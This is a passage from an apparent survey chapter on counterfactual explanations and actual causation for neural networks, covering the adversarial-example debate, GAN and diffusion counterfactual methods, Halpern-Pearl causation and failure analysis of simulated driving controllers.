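The invisible noise looks just like an adversarial attack, and researchers disagree about whether the two differ. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that there is no formal difference. They ask why the same computation gives a helpful explanation for a loan decision but a baffling image for an image classifier.

Wachter and colleagues had suggested that work on adversarial examples uses unsuitable distances, which spread the change thinly over many inputs. Browne and Swift reply that changing a single pixel can make a network misclassify most images as at least one other class. This change is as concentrated as possible and visible to people, but it still explains nothing. Browne and Swift also answer the objection that adversarial images do not come from a possible world by pointing out that such images have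 fooled networks even after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

They attribute the difference to the meaning of what changes, since income means something to a loan applicant but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. They conclude that explanations of image networks need to use meaningful features. The network's inner neurons could provide such features if, for example, one of them reliably responded to hubcaps. But few neurons seem to have a clear meaning, and researchers have found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

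Freiesleben objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts, using the thought experiment of a classifier that is always right. Such a classifier still has counterfactuals. For example, it might have classified a certain "3" as a "9" if the image had one more stroke. But it has no adversarial examples, because it never misclassifies anything.

His other criterion, closeness, matters less to him. An attack still works if a slightly smaller change would have been enough, but a counterfactual must be the nearest input with a different output, because otherwise it may include irrelevant changes. For example, a loan explanation that needlessly changes the applicant's gender would make gender look like a cause of the refusal.

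Freiesleben doubts that meaning separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, since researchers have also made adversarial examples for tables of meaningful data. For example, a dishonest applicant might get a loan by claiming two more pets than she has.

To see how a safety engineer could use these criteria, suppose a camera-based braking network fails to brake at dusk for a pedestrian in a dark coat. The specification requires braking whenever a pedestrian is on the road ahead. A search might return the same scene with invisible noise added, with a lighter coat, or with another car just in front, and the network brakes in all three cases.

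Freiesleben's misclassification criterion correctly implies that none of the images is an adversarial example, because each contains the pedestrian and braking is right. But this is true of almost any counterfactual to a safety violation, so the criterion doesn't help the engineer choose between the images. His closeness criterion distinguishes between them, but under an ordinary pixel distance it selects the noise.

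Browne and Swift's criterion works better here because it rejects the noise and keeps the lighter coat, which might lead the engineer to collect more images of dark clothing or add an infrared camera. However, it also keeps the image with the extra car, which is meaningful but doesn't explain why the network missed the pedestrian. The network may be braking for the car and still fail to detect the pedestrian. The engineer therefore also has to check whether the change concerns the hazard in the specification.

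Freiesleben seems right that the definitions differ, and Browne and Swift seem right about what makes a counterfactual worth reading. Freiesleben grants that the difference is "semantic in nature" and notes that anyone who prefers a slightly more distant answer is admitting that the distance doesn't measure relevance well. For images, this suggests measuring distance in something other than pixels.

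### Searching among realistic scenes

A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. Its training on real photographs aims to make typical codes produce realistic images. Let G be the generator and z₀ a code for which G(z₀) closely resembles the failing image. The search then minimises

λ·(N(G(z)) − y*)² + d(z, z₀).

The loss is the same as before, but the search now changes the code instead of the pixels. A good generator produces few images with carefully arranged noise, so the search has to find changes such as a lighter coat or a drier road.

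*STEEX* and *OCTET* are two methods of this kind for driving scenes. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), *STEEX* changes a scene's style but keeps its structure, while *OCTET* can also move objects. *STEEX* could lighten the missed pedestrian's coat, but only *OCTET* could move the pedestrian out of a shadow. *STEEX* also lets the user choose which category of object may change, so an engineer could limit the changes to the pedestrian.

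Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) object in *SAFE* that a smaller change might exist in a category the user did not choose. To find where to make changes, their method uses Grad-CAM, a technique that computes which regions of an image most affect the output of the network under test, based on the network's gradients. The resulting saliency map gives each pixel a value s.

In *SAFE*, Samadi and colleagues train one generator to take an image, its saliency map and the opposite decision, and to return an altered image. This replaces searching a latent space for each image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell altered images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Together they form a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator must also be able to turn the altered image back into the original, which discourages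 needless changes. The training loss penalizes each pixel by the size of its change times (1 − s), where s is the pixel's saliency. A change of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.05 where the saliency is 0.9, and 0.45 where it is 0.1.

Samadi and colleagues tested the method on BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 images of driving scenes. The network under test chose between actions such as "move forward" and "stop/slow down", and had learned them from 20,000 of these scenes. They compared *SAFE* with two general-purpose GANs. In the table, lower is better in every column except the first, and FID measures how far the statistics of the altered images are from those of real ones:

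| Method | Decision changes as intended | Mean pixel change | Sparsity score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 56.4% | 0.039 | 0.999 | 19.31 |
| AttentionGAN | 55.1% | 0.009 | 0.574 | 28.90 |
| SAFE, saliency weight 1 | 93.8% | 0.021 | 0.413 | 28.45 |
| SAFE, saliency weight 5 | 91.4% | 0.026 | 0.409 | 29.21 |

*SAFE* changes the decision far more often and concentrates its changes better. AttentionGAN changes the images less than half as much in the paper's own results, although the abstract claims that *SAFE* also stays closer to the original. This comparison is hard to interpret, since a method that barely changes an image will often fail to change the decision. The table also shows a larger mean change with the higher saliency weight, even though Samadi and colleagues write that this weight keeps images closer to the original.

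*SAFE* reports much more realistic images than *STEEX* and *OCTET*, with an FID of 28.45 against 61.35 and 54.95. But it takes the other two methods' figures from their original papers instead of running all three under the same conditions, so this is weak evidence. *STEEX* (97.3 percent) and *OCTET* (96.1 percent) changed the decision slightly more often than *SAFE*.

The examples are more informative than the averages. *SAFE* turned "stop" into "go" in one scene by making the vehicle in front fade away. In another, it faded a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle, and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues infer that the network has learned to focus on relevant features. This is plausible, but the saliency map had already steered the changes towards regions the network responds to. The second example also changes three things at once, so it can't show which changes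 were needed to flip the decision.

The quality of the saliency map matters here, and some techniques may produce poor ones. Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, compared several techniques for finding important pixels. They disturbed the pixels each technique marked and checked whether the network's prediction changed. On handwritten digits, it changed in 18.9 percent of cases for Grad-CAM and 96.0 percent for their own method, TRACER. Digits are very different from street scenes, and the test comes from the developers of a competing method. Still, anyone using *SAFE* should check that disturbing the highlighted regions affects the decision.

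TRACER also generates counterfactuals with a GAN. Its training loss is

(1 − λ)·L_GAN + λ·d(x*, x_nn),

where L_GAN is the usual GAN loss, x* is the generated image and x_nn is the real example of the target class most similar to it. The second term pulls each counterfactual towards something that exists. For a missed pedestrian, this could mean the nearest real scene in which the network braked. But the formula has no explicit term for closeness to the original image, so the result may resemble a real scene that differs in many ways from the one under investigation. Diallo and colleagues used digits, everyday photographs and network traffic, and no driving data. The figure of 96.0 percent does not measure the quality of the counterfactuals.

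### Diffusion models

Newer methods often replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. To make a counterfactual, one can add some noise to the original image and let the model remove it, using the tested network's gradient to push each step towards the desired output. The model tends to remove invisible patterns along with the noise.

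Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, first use a saliency technique to choose the region to modify. They then prune parts of an adversarial attack's gradient and combine the attack with a latent diffusion model. Using adversarial search as a helpful component fits Browne and Swift's view that the computation itself was never the problem. Luu and colleagues say that their method works for ordinary classifiers, without a second classifier trained to resist attacks.

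Diffusion is slow because each image takes many steps. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) confine the changes to the regions that matter for the decision. Their method requires no additional training, and they report that it runs more than 30 times faster than its baseline and matches or outperforms the best earlier methods on five benchmark datasets. If the baseline took a minute per image, a thousand failing frames would take it about 17 hours, compared with about half an hour for *MaskDiME*. At that speed, an engineer could look for patterns across many failures instead of studying a handful.

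*LeapFactual* (2025) addresses a different problem. The network's decision boundary may be in the wrong place, as it always is for a safety violation. A search that stops just past this boundary may find an image on which the network brakes for no good reason, such as one where the road is a slightly different shade. The paper's method uses flow matching to learn how to move between latent codes, and the paper claims reliable results even where the true and learned boundaries differ. Training takes considerably more computation as the latent code gets longer, which is a drawback for detailed scenes.

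### How the generator's biases enter the explanation

A counterfactual image depends on both the network under test and the generator. In the *SAFE* example, the traffic light may be green because the tested network required a green light to predict "go", or because green lights are common in scenes labelled "go" and the generator learned to add them. The image looks the same in both cases. To find out which explanation is right, the engineer can undo the change to the light, keep the other changes and run the network again.

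Generators also link features that happen to occur together. If bright coats appear mostly in daylight photographs, lightening the coat may brighten the sky too, and the engineer might attribute the failure to the coat when the darkness caused it. *LeapFactual* lists such entanglement in the latent space, along with imbalanced datasets, as problems for future work. Rare cases are especially difficult because a generator trained on almost no images of wheelchair users may be unable to produce one. The search would then never reveal that the network would have braked for a person on foot but not for one in a wheelchair.

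Requiring realistic images can also hide the fault. Suppose a few defective camera pixels caused the miss. A generator trained on clean photographs may leave them out when it reconstructs the scene, and the network might then brake on the reconstruction G(z₀) before the search has changed anything. Running the network on G(z₀) before the search is therefore a useful check. If the violation has already disappeared, the search starts from an image that lacks the failure it is meant to explain.

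### Matching scenes instead of generating them

One can avoid the generator by comparing existing images. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, did this for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They trained it on 7,394 images from the driving simulator CARLA. For each pedestrian, they scored the network's outline against the true one by dividing the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover, so a score of 1 is a perfect fit.

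The simulator has a limited set of pedestrian types, each with its own 3D model, and the network did much worse on types 9 and 23 than on the best four. These two types might have scored badly because of how they look, or because their pedestrians happened to stand further away or behind parked cars. An engineer who assumes the problem is how they look might generate more training images of both.

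To separate these possibilities, Gannamaneni and colleagues paired pedestrians of different types that were otherwise as similar as possible. They compared distance from the car, the visible share of the body, the number of pixels, the size of the surrounding box and its horizontal position, and discarded pairs that were too dissimilar. The table shows how far types 9 and 23 fell short of each of the best types:

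| Compared with | Type 9, all pedestrians | Type 9, matched pairs | Type 23, all pedestrians | Type 23, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Type 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Type 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Type 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

For type 9, the gap nearly vanishes, and against type 26 it reverses slightly. The other attributes therefore explain most of type 9's poor score. Type 4 pedestrians that resembled a type 9 pedestrian in those attributes averaged only 0.41, while the remaining type 4 pedestrians averaged 0.60. More images of type 9 would probably be a waste of money, and the training data already contained about as many of them as of types 4 and 24. For type 23 the gap grows, so its appearance probably matters. The training data had only half as many examples of type 23 as of type 26, so adding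 more is a sensible remedy, though Gannamaneni and colleagues did not retrain the network to confirm this.

Their analysis covers only pedestrians whom the network detected at least in part, so it concerns poor outlines. Pedestrians whom the network missed completely are in the most danger, and they might show a different pattern. Matching also accounts only for recorded attributes. If type 23 often stood in front of dark walls, for example, the pairs would not reveal it.

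A more direct test would be to replace a type 23 pedestrian with a type 26 one in the same position, leave the rest of the scene unchanged and run the network again. A simulator makes this possible, but Gannamaneni and colleagues considered that it would take too many resources to test as many cases as a meaningful analysis would need.

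## Testing whether the changed factor is a cause

Swapping one pedestrian for another in a simulator, with the rest of the scene unchanged, is an intervention because it sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. Most counterfactual inputs come instead from a search for any nearby input on which the network avoids the violation. The result shows that a certain change would have been enough to avoid the violation, but doesn't by itself show that whatever changed was the cause.

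The toy car shows why a changed factor isn't necessarily a cause. Under L∞, the nearest compliant input differs from the running example in all three variables, but under L1 it differs only in speed or distance. Lowering the glare alone would also have prevented the violation. Each answer suggests a different cause, although the network and the failure are the same.

To test for causes, one needs a model of how the inputs come about and a definition of what counts as a cause.

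### A causal model with rain

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. A context assigns a value to each exogenous variable. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, each context determines exactly one value for every endogenous variable.

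Suppose that rain R runs from 0 (dry) to 1 (heavy), that a wet road reflects more light into the camera, and that the car slows down in the wet:

g = 0.2 + 0.7R, s = 0.9 − 0.2R, d = 0.3.

The network stays the same. Heavy rain produces the running example, where y = −0.1 and the car doesn't brake. In dry weather the glare is 0.2 and the closing speed is 0.9, so y = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 and the car brakes by a wide margin. For rain between these two levels, y = 1.0 − 1.1R, so the car brakes whenever R is at most about 0.91.

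An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. To set the glare to 0.8, we replace g = 0.2 + 0.7R with g = 0.8 and leave the other equations unchanged. The rain continues and the closing speed stays at 0.7, roughly as they would if we changed the glare by fitting a lens hood.

Another counterfactual is that the car would have braked had the glare been 0.8, with speed and distance unchanged. No weather in this model produces that input, because a closing speed of 0.7 requires R = 1 and a glare of 0.8 requires R = 0.86. The statement is true of the network, which accepts any three numbers, but it doesn't describe a situation the unmodified car could have met on this road. It is relevant to the world only if something can lower the glare without changing the rain, and we can't learn from the network whether anything can.

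### Lens hood or lighter rain

Whether the statement "the car would have braked if the glare had been 0.83" is true depends on what reduced the glare. If a lens hood reduced it, the closing speed stays at 0.7, so y = 0.8 − 0.83 = −0.03 and the car still fails to brake. If slightly lighter rain reduced it, then R = 0.9 and the closing speed is 0.72, so y = 0.84 − 0.83 = 0.01 and the car brakes.

The reading with lighter rain is a backtracking counterfactual. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops a general theory of such counterfactuals within structural causal models. Backtracking keeps all the model's equations and traces the difference back to changed background conditions, with a preference for small changes, whereas an intervention keeps the background conditions and replaces an equation.

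Backtracking often gives several answers. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, X = U₁, Y = X + U₂ and Z = X + Y + U₃, where the U's are background conditions. The actual values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. Intervening to set Y to 3 gives Z = 3. Under backtracking, the extra unit in Y could come from U₂, which also gives Z = 3, from X, which gives Z = 4, or half from each, which gives Z = 3.5. To choose between these, one has to specify how readily each background condition changes. The rain model avoids this problem only because it has a single background condition.

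Backtracking can also have no answer, as with a glare of 0.8 at a closing speed of 0.7.

Another limitation matters more to engineers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that backtracking counterfactuals cannot distinguish two models that have the same solution in every context. Suppose the car slows down in response to the glare its camera reports, rather than directly in response to the rain, with s = 0.9 − 2(g − 0.2)/7. For every amount of rain, this model produces the same speed and glare as the original one, so all backtracking answers are the same too. But the lens hood has a different effect. With the glare at 0.83, the car speeds up to 0.72 and brakes, whereas in the original model it failed. Because backtracking doesn't depend on such differences, it requires less causal knowledge than predicting the effect of an intervention.

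They regard the two kinds of counterfactual as suited to different tasks, which seems right. An engineer deciding whether to fit a hood needs the interventional kind, while an investigator who wants to know how conditions would have had to differ that day may prefer the backtracking kind. The method of Wachter and colleagues produces neither, since it changes some inputs and holds the rest at their actual values without modelling how the inputs depend on one another. Critics have faulted it both for not treating the change as an intervention and for ignoring the causal laws that connect the inputs.

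In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023), Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues train a separate generative model for each variable in a causal model of images. They run these models backwards to recover the background conditions of an observed image, find the smallest change in those conditions that would give the image a requested property, and run the models forwards to generate the new image. In one test on handwritten digits, stroke thickness influences brightness, so thicker strokes are brighter. When asked for a brighter digit, the method also thickens the strokes, whereas intervening on brightness leaves their thickness unchanged and produces images unlike those in the data.

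These unusual images can be what a safety engineer wants, although Kladny and colleagues see them as a weakness when interventions are used to learn how the data arose. A picture of a wet road with little glare may be unlike anything in the training data, but a camera with a new lens hood would record one.

The method depends on having the right causal graph. When Kladny and colleagues reversed the arrow between thickness and brightness, the answers to questions about thickness began to vary with the choice of distance, which they should not. The method also assumes that no hidden factor, such as unrecorded weather on a road, influences several variables at once.

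### What makes something an actual cause

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test from law, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test fails in a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, so her throw is not a but-for cause, even though almost everyone would say that she broke the bottle.

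Halpern and Pearl designed the definition behind IBM's red dots to handle such cases. It covers actual causes, meaning causes of one particular event. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome, such as the car failing to brake. In the modified version, X = x is an actual cause of φ in a given context if three conditions hold:

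- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of variables (possibly empty), such that φ would not have happened if one had set X to x′ and held W at its actual values.
- AC3: No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty and X is a single variable, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes unnecessary factors from a cause. Without it, as Halpern remarks, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing. In the toy car example, speed, distance and glare together fail AC3 because changing the glare alone is enough to change the outcome.

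The set W, called a contingency, makes it possible to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Suppose the model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle. Its actual value is "no" because the bottle had already shattered. If that variable is held at "no" and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whichever variables are held at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause. A model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle could not distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's.

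The earlier versions of the definition allow W to take values it did not actually have, subject to further restrictions. Halpern dropped this because what actually happened makes Suzy, and not Billy, responsible. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition, including his own, is right, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

### Two faults that each suffice

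Another car's camera has two possible faults, glare (G) and mud on the lens (M). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The car brakes if y = 0.5 − G − M is at least 0, so either fault alone is enough to stop it from braking. One day both are present and y = −1.5.

Removing only the glare or only the mud would have left y at −0.5, and the car would still have failed. Philosophers call this overdetermination: neither factor is a but-for cause, so an investigator who tests one factor at a time would rule out both as causes.

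Under the modified definition, contingencies don't help here, because the car can't brake while the mud is held at its actual value, whatever the glare does. Setting both faults to 0 gives y = 0.5, so the pair satisfies AC2. Neither fault satisfies AC2 alone, so the pair also satisfies AC3. The pair is therefore the cause, and each fault is only part of it. The earlier versions of the definition allow the contingency in which the lens is clean. In that contingency the glare determines the outcome, so each fault is a cause by itself.

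Halpern gives an example with the same structure, a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started on its own. He says the earlier versions arguably have an advantage here because they call each factor a cause. The modified version can distinguish this case from one where the fire needs both. If the car's rule were y = 1.5 − G − M, it would fail only with both faults present, and each would be a but-for cause. A report should therefore explain what it means by "the glare and the mud together caused the failure", since many readers would take it to mean both were needed.

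Whether a factor counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose someone adds a variable B for "mud without glare" and writes that the car fails if G = 1 or B = 1, which describes the same failures as before. With both faults present, B is 0. If B is held at 0 and the glare is removed, the car brakes, so the glare is now a cause on its own. Removing the mud changes nothing, and the mud is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern gives this construction for the forest fire and defends the dependence on variables, because choosing them is how the modeler specifies which aspects of the mechanism matter. After an accident, this dependence is a reason to ask who built the model, since a camera supplier and a cleaning contractor could choose different variables, agree on every prediction and still disagree about the cause.

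The definition gives several causes in the rain model. Rain is one, since y would have been 1.0 in dry weather. Glare is another, since intervening to set it to 0.2 in heavy rain gives y = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The closing speed is also a cause, because at 0.9 in heavy rain y would have been 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Slowing down in the rain was therefore a cause of the car's failure to brake. This is true of the network, and rather alarming, but it does not mean that cars should drive faster in the wet.

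Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causation involves more than structural equations, and he added a theory of what is normal. In a later version, developed with Christopher Hitchcock, the imagined situation must be at least as normal as the actual one for a factor to count as a cause. If driving at full speed in heavy rain is less normal than slowing down, the closing speed no longer counts as a cause. Dry weather is normal enough, so the rain still counts. Whether the glare counts depends on whether cameras of this kind normally have hoods. These rankings are judgments about roads and good engineering, so people who accept the same equations may rank the situations differently.

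### Computing causes with a verifier

Researchers have used SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, to compute actual causes in systems built from discrete parts. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023) points out that this method does not extend to neural networks, because their inputs, outputs and internal values are generally continuous and nobody can interpret how information flows inside them.

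Strobel and colleagues look for causes among the network's inputs rather than its internals. In their causal model of the inputs, every variable is 0 or 1. The algorithm tries single variables first, then pairs, and so on up to a chosen maximum size. It skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, which enforces AC3.

For each candidate, the algorithm works out the region of inputs that the network could receive if the candidate's values changed, allowing for every permitted contingency. It then bounds the network's output over that region. In terms of the car:

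1. If the upper bound is below 0, no input in the region makes the car brake, and the algorithm discards the candidate.
2. If the lower bound is at least 0, every input in the region makes the car brake, and the algorithm accepts the candidate as a cause.
3. Otherwise it splits the region by fixing another variable and repeats the test on the parts.

The algorithm starts with interval arithmetic, which is fast but gives loose bounds. If those bounds are inconclusive, it uses CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines. CROWN gives tighter bounds and also shows which variable most influences the output, which helps in choosing where to split.

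A yes-or-no version of the rain model shows how this works. Let G mean high glare and S mean that the car has slowed down, with G = R and S = R, and write the network's output as y = 1.0 − 0.7G − 0.4S. With R = G = S = 1, this is −0.1 as before. The algorithm first tests R. When R changes to 0, G and S can each change to 0 or be held at 1 by a contingency. With G and S each ranging from 0 to 1, y lies between −0.1 and 1.0, which includes both braking and not braking. The algorithm then splits on G, which has the larger effect. In the half where G = 0, y lies between 0.6 and 1.0, so the car always brakes and R is a cause. Changing G alone gives 0.6 and changing S alone gives 0.3, so both are causes too, and the algorithm can skip all larger sets.

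Changing only the glare or only the mud gives −0.5, so the algorithm discards both single candidates. Changing both gives 0.5, so it accepts the pair.

Strobel and colleagues claim that the algorithm finds every minimal cause up to the maximum size. This guarantee is strong, but it is relative to the causal model, which someone has to supply. Reducing continuous quantities to two values can also change which factors count as causes. If "low glare" meant 0.85 instead of 0.2, lowering the glare would leave y at −0.05 and the glare would no longer be a cause. The number of candidate sets also grows quickly with the maximum size. With 50 variables, there are 20,875 sets of up to three and about 2.4 million of up to five.

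The experiments are preliminary and cover only the risk-score network for a security protocol, so none involves a vehicle or a camera. Strobel and colleagues report that in most cases their method outperformed brute force, integer programming and a heuristic search as the networks, the causes or the number of users in the protocol grew. They give no running times or network sizes, so it is not yet clear how large a network the method can handle.

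The heuristic search comes from *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025). It adapts beam search, which keeps only a limited number of promising candidates at each step. The user can trade quality for speed, and where the structure of the system is available, a second algorithm divides the search into smaller problems. The approach also covers models that involve chance and models whose variables take more than two values, so it could handle the continuous rain model directly. However, Strobel and colleagues found that on their benchmark the search often returned only some of the causes. A few causes found quickly may be enough to start debugging, but concluding that the camera was not a cause requires an exhaustive search.

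### How much an ordinary counterfactual reveals

Most engineers will have only a list of counterfactual inputs, without a causal model or a complete search. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) examines what engineers can learn from such a list about the causes of a network's output. He uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition, under which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while all other variables keep their values.

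If changing a single input flips the output, that input satisfies this definition of a cause. When a counterfactual changes several inputs, Baron treats them as one combined variable, which then satisfies the definition. He calls each of these inputs part of the cause if it is not a cause on its own. He concludes that every correct counterfactual contains some causal information.

This guarantee does not rule out irrelevant inputs, because Baron's definition has no counterpart to AC3. Suppose the network had a fourth input, the volume of the car radio, with no effect on the output. A careless search might flip the output by lowering both the glare and the volume, and the radio would then count as part of a cause. To avoid this, one can undo each change separately and run the network again, as with the green traffic light in the *SAFE* example.

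Baron also shows that a list of counterfactuals can omit causes because it favors nearby inputs, whereas Woodward's definition accepts any change that flips the output, however large. For the toy car, a search that returns only the nearest answers under L1 never includes glare. Baron imagines a bank that hides the role of race in its loan decisions by choosing a distance under which any change of race counts as very large. A car manufacturer could similarly keep its camera out of every explanation while publishing only true counterfactuals.

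Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first would contain every input that caused the output, alone or in combination, and would be guaranteed complete. The second would contain ordinary counterfactuals chosen for their practical value. For the toy car, the list of causes would include speed, distance and glare, while the practical list might contain only the reduction in glare. Baron acknowledges that nobody has shown that computing the complete list is feasible. Strobel and colleagues' algorithm is a step toward computing it for yes-or-no variables.

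Even a complete list of this kind would omit the rain, because Baron asks which of the model's inputs led to its output, and rain is not an input. When inputs depend on one another, he recommends grouping them. Grouping speed and glare into one variable in the rain model would identify them as joint causes of the failure, but it would not show that a lens hood could act on glare separately.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

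*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two problems with intervening inside a network, for example by switching off a neuron and measuring how the output changes. Both also affect tests that change the network's input.

Testing one neuron at a time can miss causes when the outcome is overdetermined. Suppose two neurons A₁ and A₂ both have the value 1 and feed a third whose value is the smaller of 1 and A₁ + A₂. Switching off either neuron alone leaves the third at 1, so the test misses both. Trained networks contain a lot of redundancy, and Mueller argues that such tests probably miss many components. Testing every combination of neurons would solve the problem, but there are far too many combinations to test.

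Mueller recommends a remedy that takes less computation, which is to add a factor where it is absent as well as remove it where it is present. In the car with two faults, removing the mud does nothing. But adding mud when the lens is clean and there is no glare lowers y from 0.5 to −0.5, and the car fails. Discovering this takes only one extra run per factor. The result shows that mud can produce the failure, but not that it did so on the day in question. Billy's throw would also pass this test, since his rock would have broken the bottle had he been alone.

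Mueller argues that missing a few causes matters even when there are many to search through, because the omissions aren't random. A network may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the findings would systematically leave those kinds out. In safety work, a missed cause can also leave a failure unfixed. If a team finds the mud and cleans the lens, the car will still fail in glare.

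A better objection is that networks are continuous. Causes usually add up, so removing one changes the output a little even if it doesn't flip the decision. Mueller largely agrees, writing that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, although in some known cases a backup component takes over when another is switched off. He also points out that researchers usually apply a threshold and discard small effects, so they can still miss a cause. In the car with two faults, removing the mud raises the output from −1.5 to −0.5, a change that an engineer will miss if they record only whether the car brakes.

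The other problem is that a cause of a cause is not always a cause of the final effect. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would have been fine without it. Similarly, oncoming headlights can make a car's camera reduce its exposure, and without that reduction the image would be too washed out for the network to brake. The reduction made the braking possible, but the car would also have braked without the headlights.

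Mueller cites Halpern's result that when A causes B and B causes C, A also causes C if every path from A to C runs through B and A can bring about every possible value of B. Mueller thinks individual neurons are unlikely to meet these conditions, because a signal can usually take many routes through a layer. The network's inputs taken together lie on every path from the weather to the brakes, but rain cannot bring about every combination of inputs, as the glare of 0.8 at a closing speed of 0.7 shows. So even after establishing that the rain raised the glare and that the glare stopped the car from braking, an investigator still has to remove the rain and run the whole model again.

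## Explaining failures of controllers and vehicles

Rerunning the whole model takes more work when a network makes many decisions in a row. A controller acts on its sensor readings, and each action changes the next readings. The safety specification usually covers the whole run, for example by requiring the car to stop before it reaches the obstacle.

Correcting one decision may not be enough to meet such a specification. Suppose the toy car decides at every time step whether to brake. Braking lowers the closing speed s by 0.1. At the end of each step, the distance d shrinks by a tenth of s. The car starts from the running example, s = 0.7 and d = 0.3, with a steady glare of 0.9. On the first step it doesn't brake, so d falls to 0.23. The shorter distance raises the output to 2 × 0.47 − 0.9 = 0.04, and the car brakes on the second step. But the lower speed pushes the output below 0 again.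 The car brakes on every other step and hits the obstacle at a closing speed of 0.4.

A glare of 0.8 makes the car brake at the start. Over the whole run, though, it only moves the braking to the first, third and fifth steps, and the car still hits the obstacle at 0.4. Without glare, the car brakes on every step and stops at a distance of 0.09. So the statement "the car would have braked had the glare been 0.8" is true of the first decision but doesn't explain the crash.

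### Setting up a model of one failure

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies Halpern's account of actual causes to whole runs of a cyber-physical system, which is a computer that controls a physical machine. The system in the paper is a simulated car in LiteRacer, a lightweight driving simulator. A neural network receives a laser scan of the track ahead and sets the car's acceleration and steering. The car has to reach the end of the track without hitting any of the round obstacles.

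Elimelech and colleagues' causal model of a crash has one variable for each obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it has been removed. Another variable, O, is 1 if the run ends in the same failure as the original. Running the simulator gives O for any combination of obstacles, without looking inside the network. Earlier models for image classifiers worked similarly, but blacked out pixels instead of removing obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues argue that copying those models unchanged gives wrong explanations, and they set three rules to avoid this.

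One rule is to vary the elements of a scene and keep its parameters fixed. Elements are optional parts, such as obstacles, while parameters are properties every scene needs, such as the shape and width of the track. Changing the track would also move every obstacle, because the simulator places obstacles relative to it. Under this rule, every explanation depends on the parameters without stating them, so even if a sharp bend contributed to the crash, the explanation will include only obstacles.

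Explanations should also contain only elements that the system observed. If the car crashes early, the obstacles near the end of the track played no part, because the car never saw them. They still have to stay in the simulation, since removing an early obstacle may let the car drive on and reach them.

The remaining rule is to ask about the type of failure that occurred. In one of the paper's examples, the car still crashes after an obstacle is removed, but in a different place. If the model recorded only "crash" or "no crash", the remaining obstacles would count as an explanation of the original crash, even though they produce a different one. Recording the exact path would be too strict, because the slightest change to the scene alters the path, and no two failures would count as the same. The engineer therefore has to group similar failures. In LiteRacer, two crashes are of the same type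 if the car hits the same obstacle. The grouping is harder to choose on a real road, where it isn't obvious, for instance, whether hitting the same cyclist at half the speed is the same failure.

All of this assumes that the scene alone determines the run. If sensor noise can change the outcome, a single rerun doesn't establish whether an obstacle mattered.

### What suffices for a crash and what prevents it

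A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of elements that reproduces the failure when the others are removed. To test a set, one adds only its obstacles to an empty track and checks whether the failure occurs (O = 1). Elimelech and colleagues looked for such explanations.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) adds the necessary explanation, a minimal set of elements whose removal from the original scene prevents that failure, giving O = 0. In both definitions, "minimal" means that no smaller part of the set meets the condition. Because the obstacles in this model don't depend on one another, a necessary explanation is the same as an actual cause under Halpern's modified definition.

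The car with glare and mud on its lens shows how sufficient and necessary explanations differ. If either fault alone stops the car from braking, the glare and the mud are each a sufficient explanation, and the one necessary explanation contains both. If the car fails to brake only when both faults are present, the one sufficient explanation contains both, and each fault is a necessary explanation by itself.

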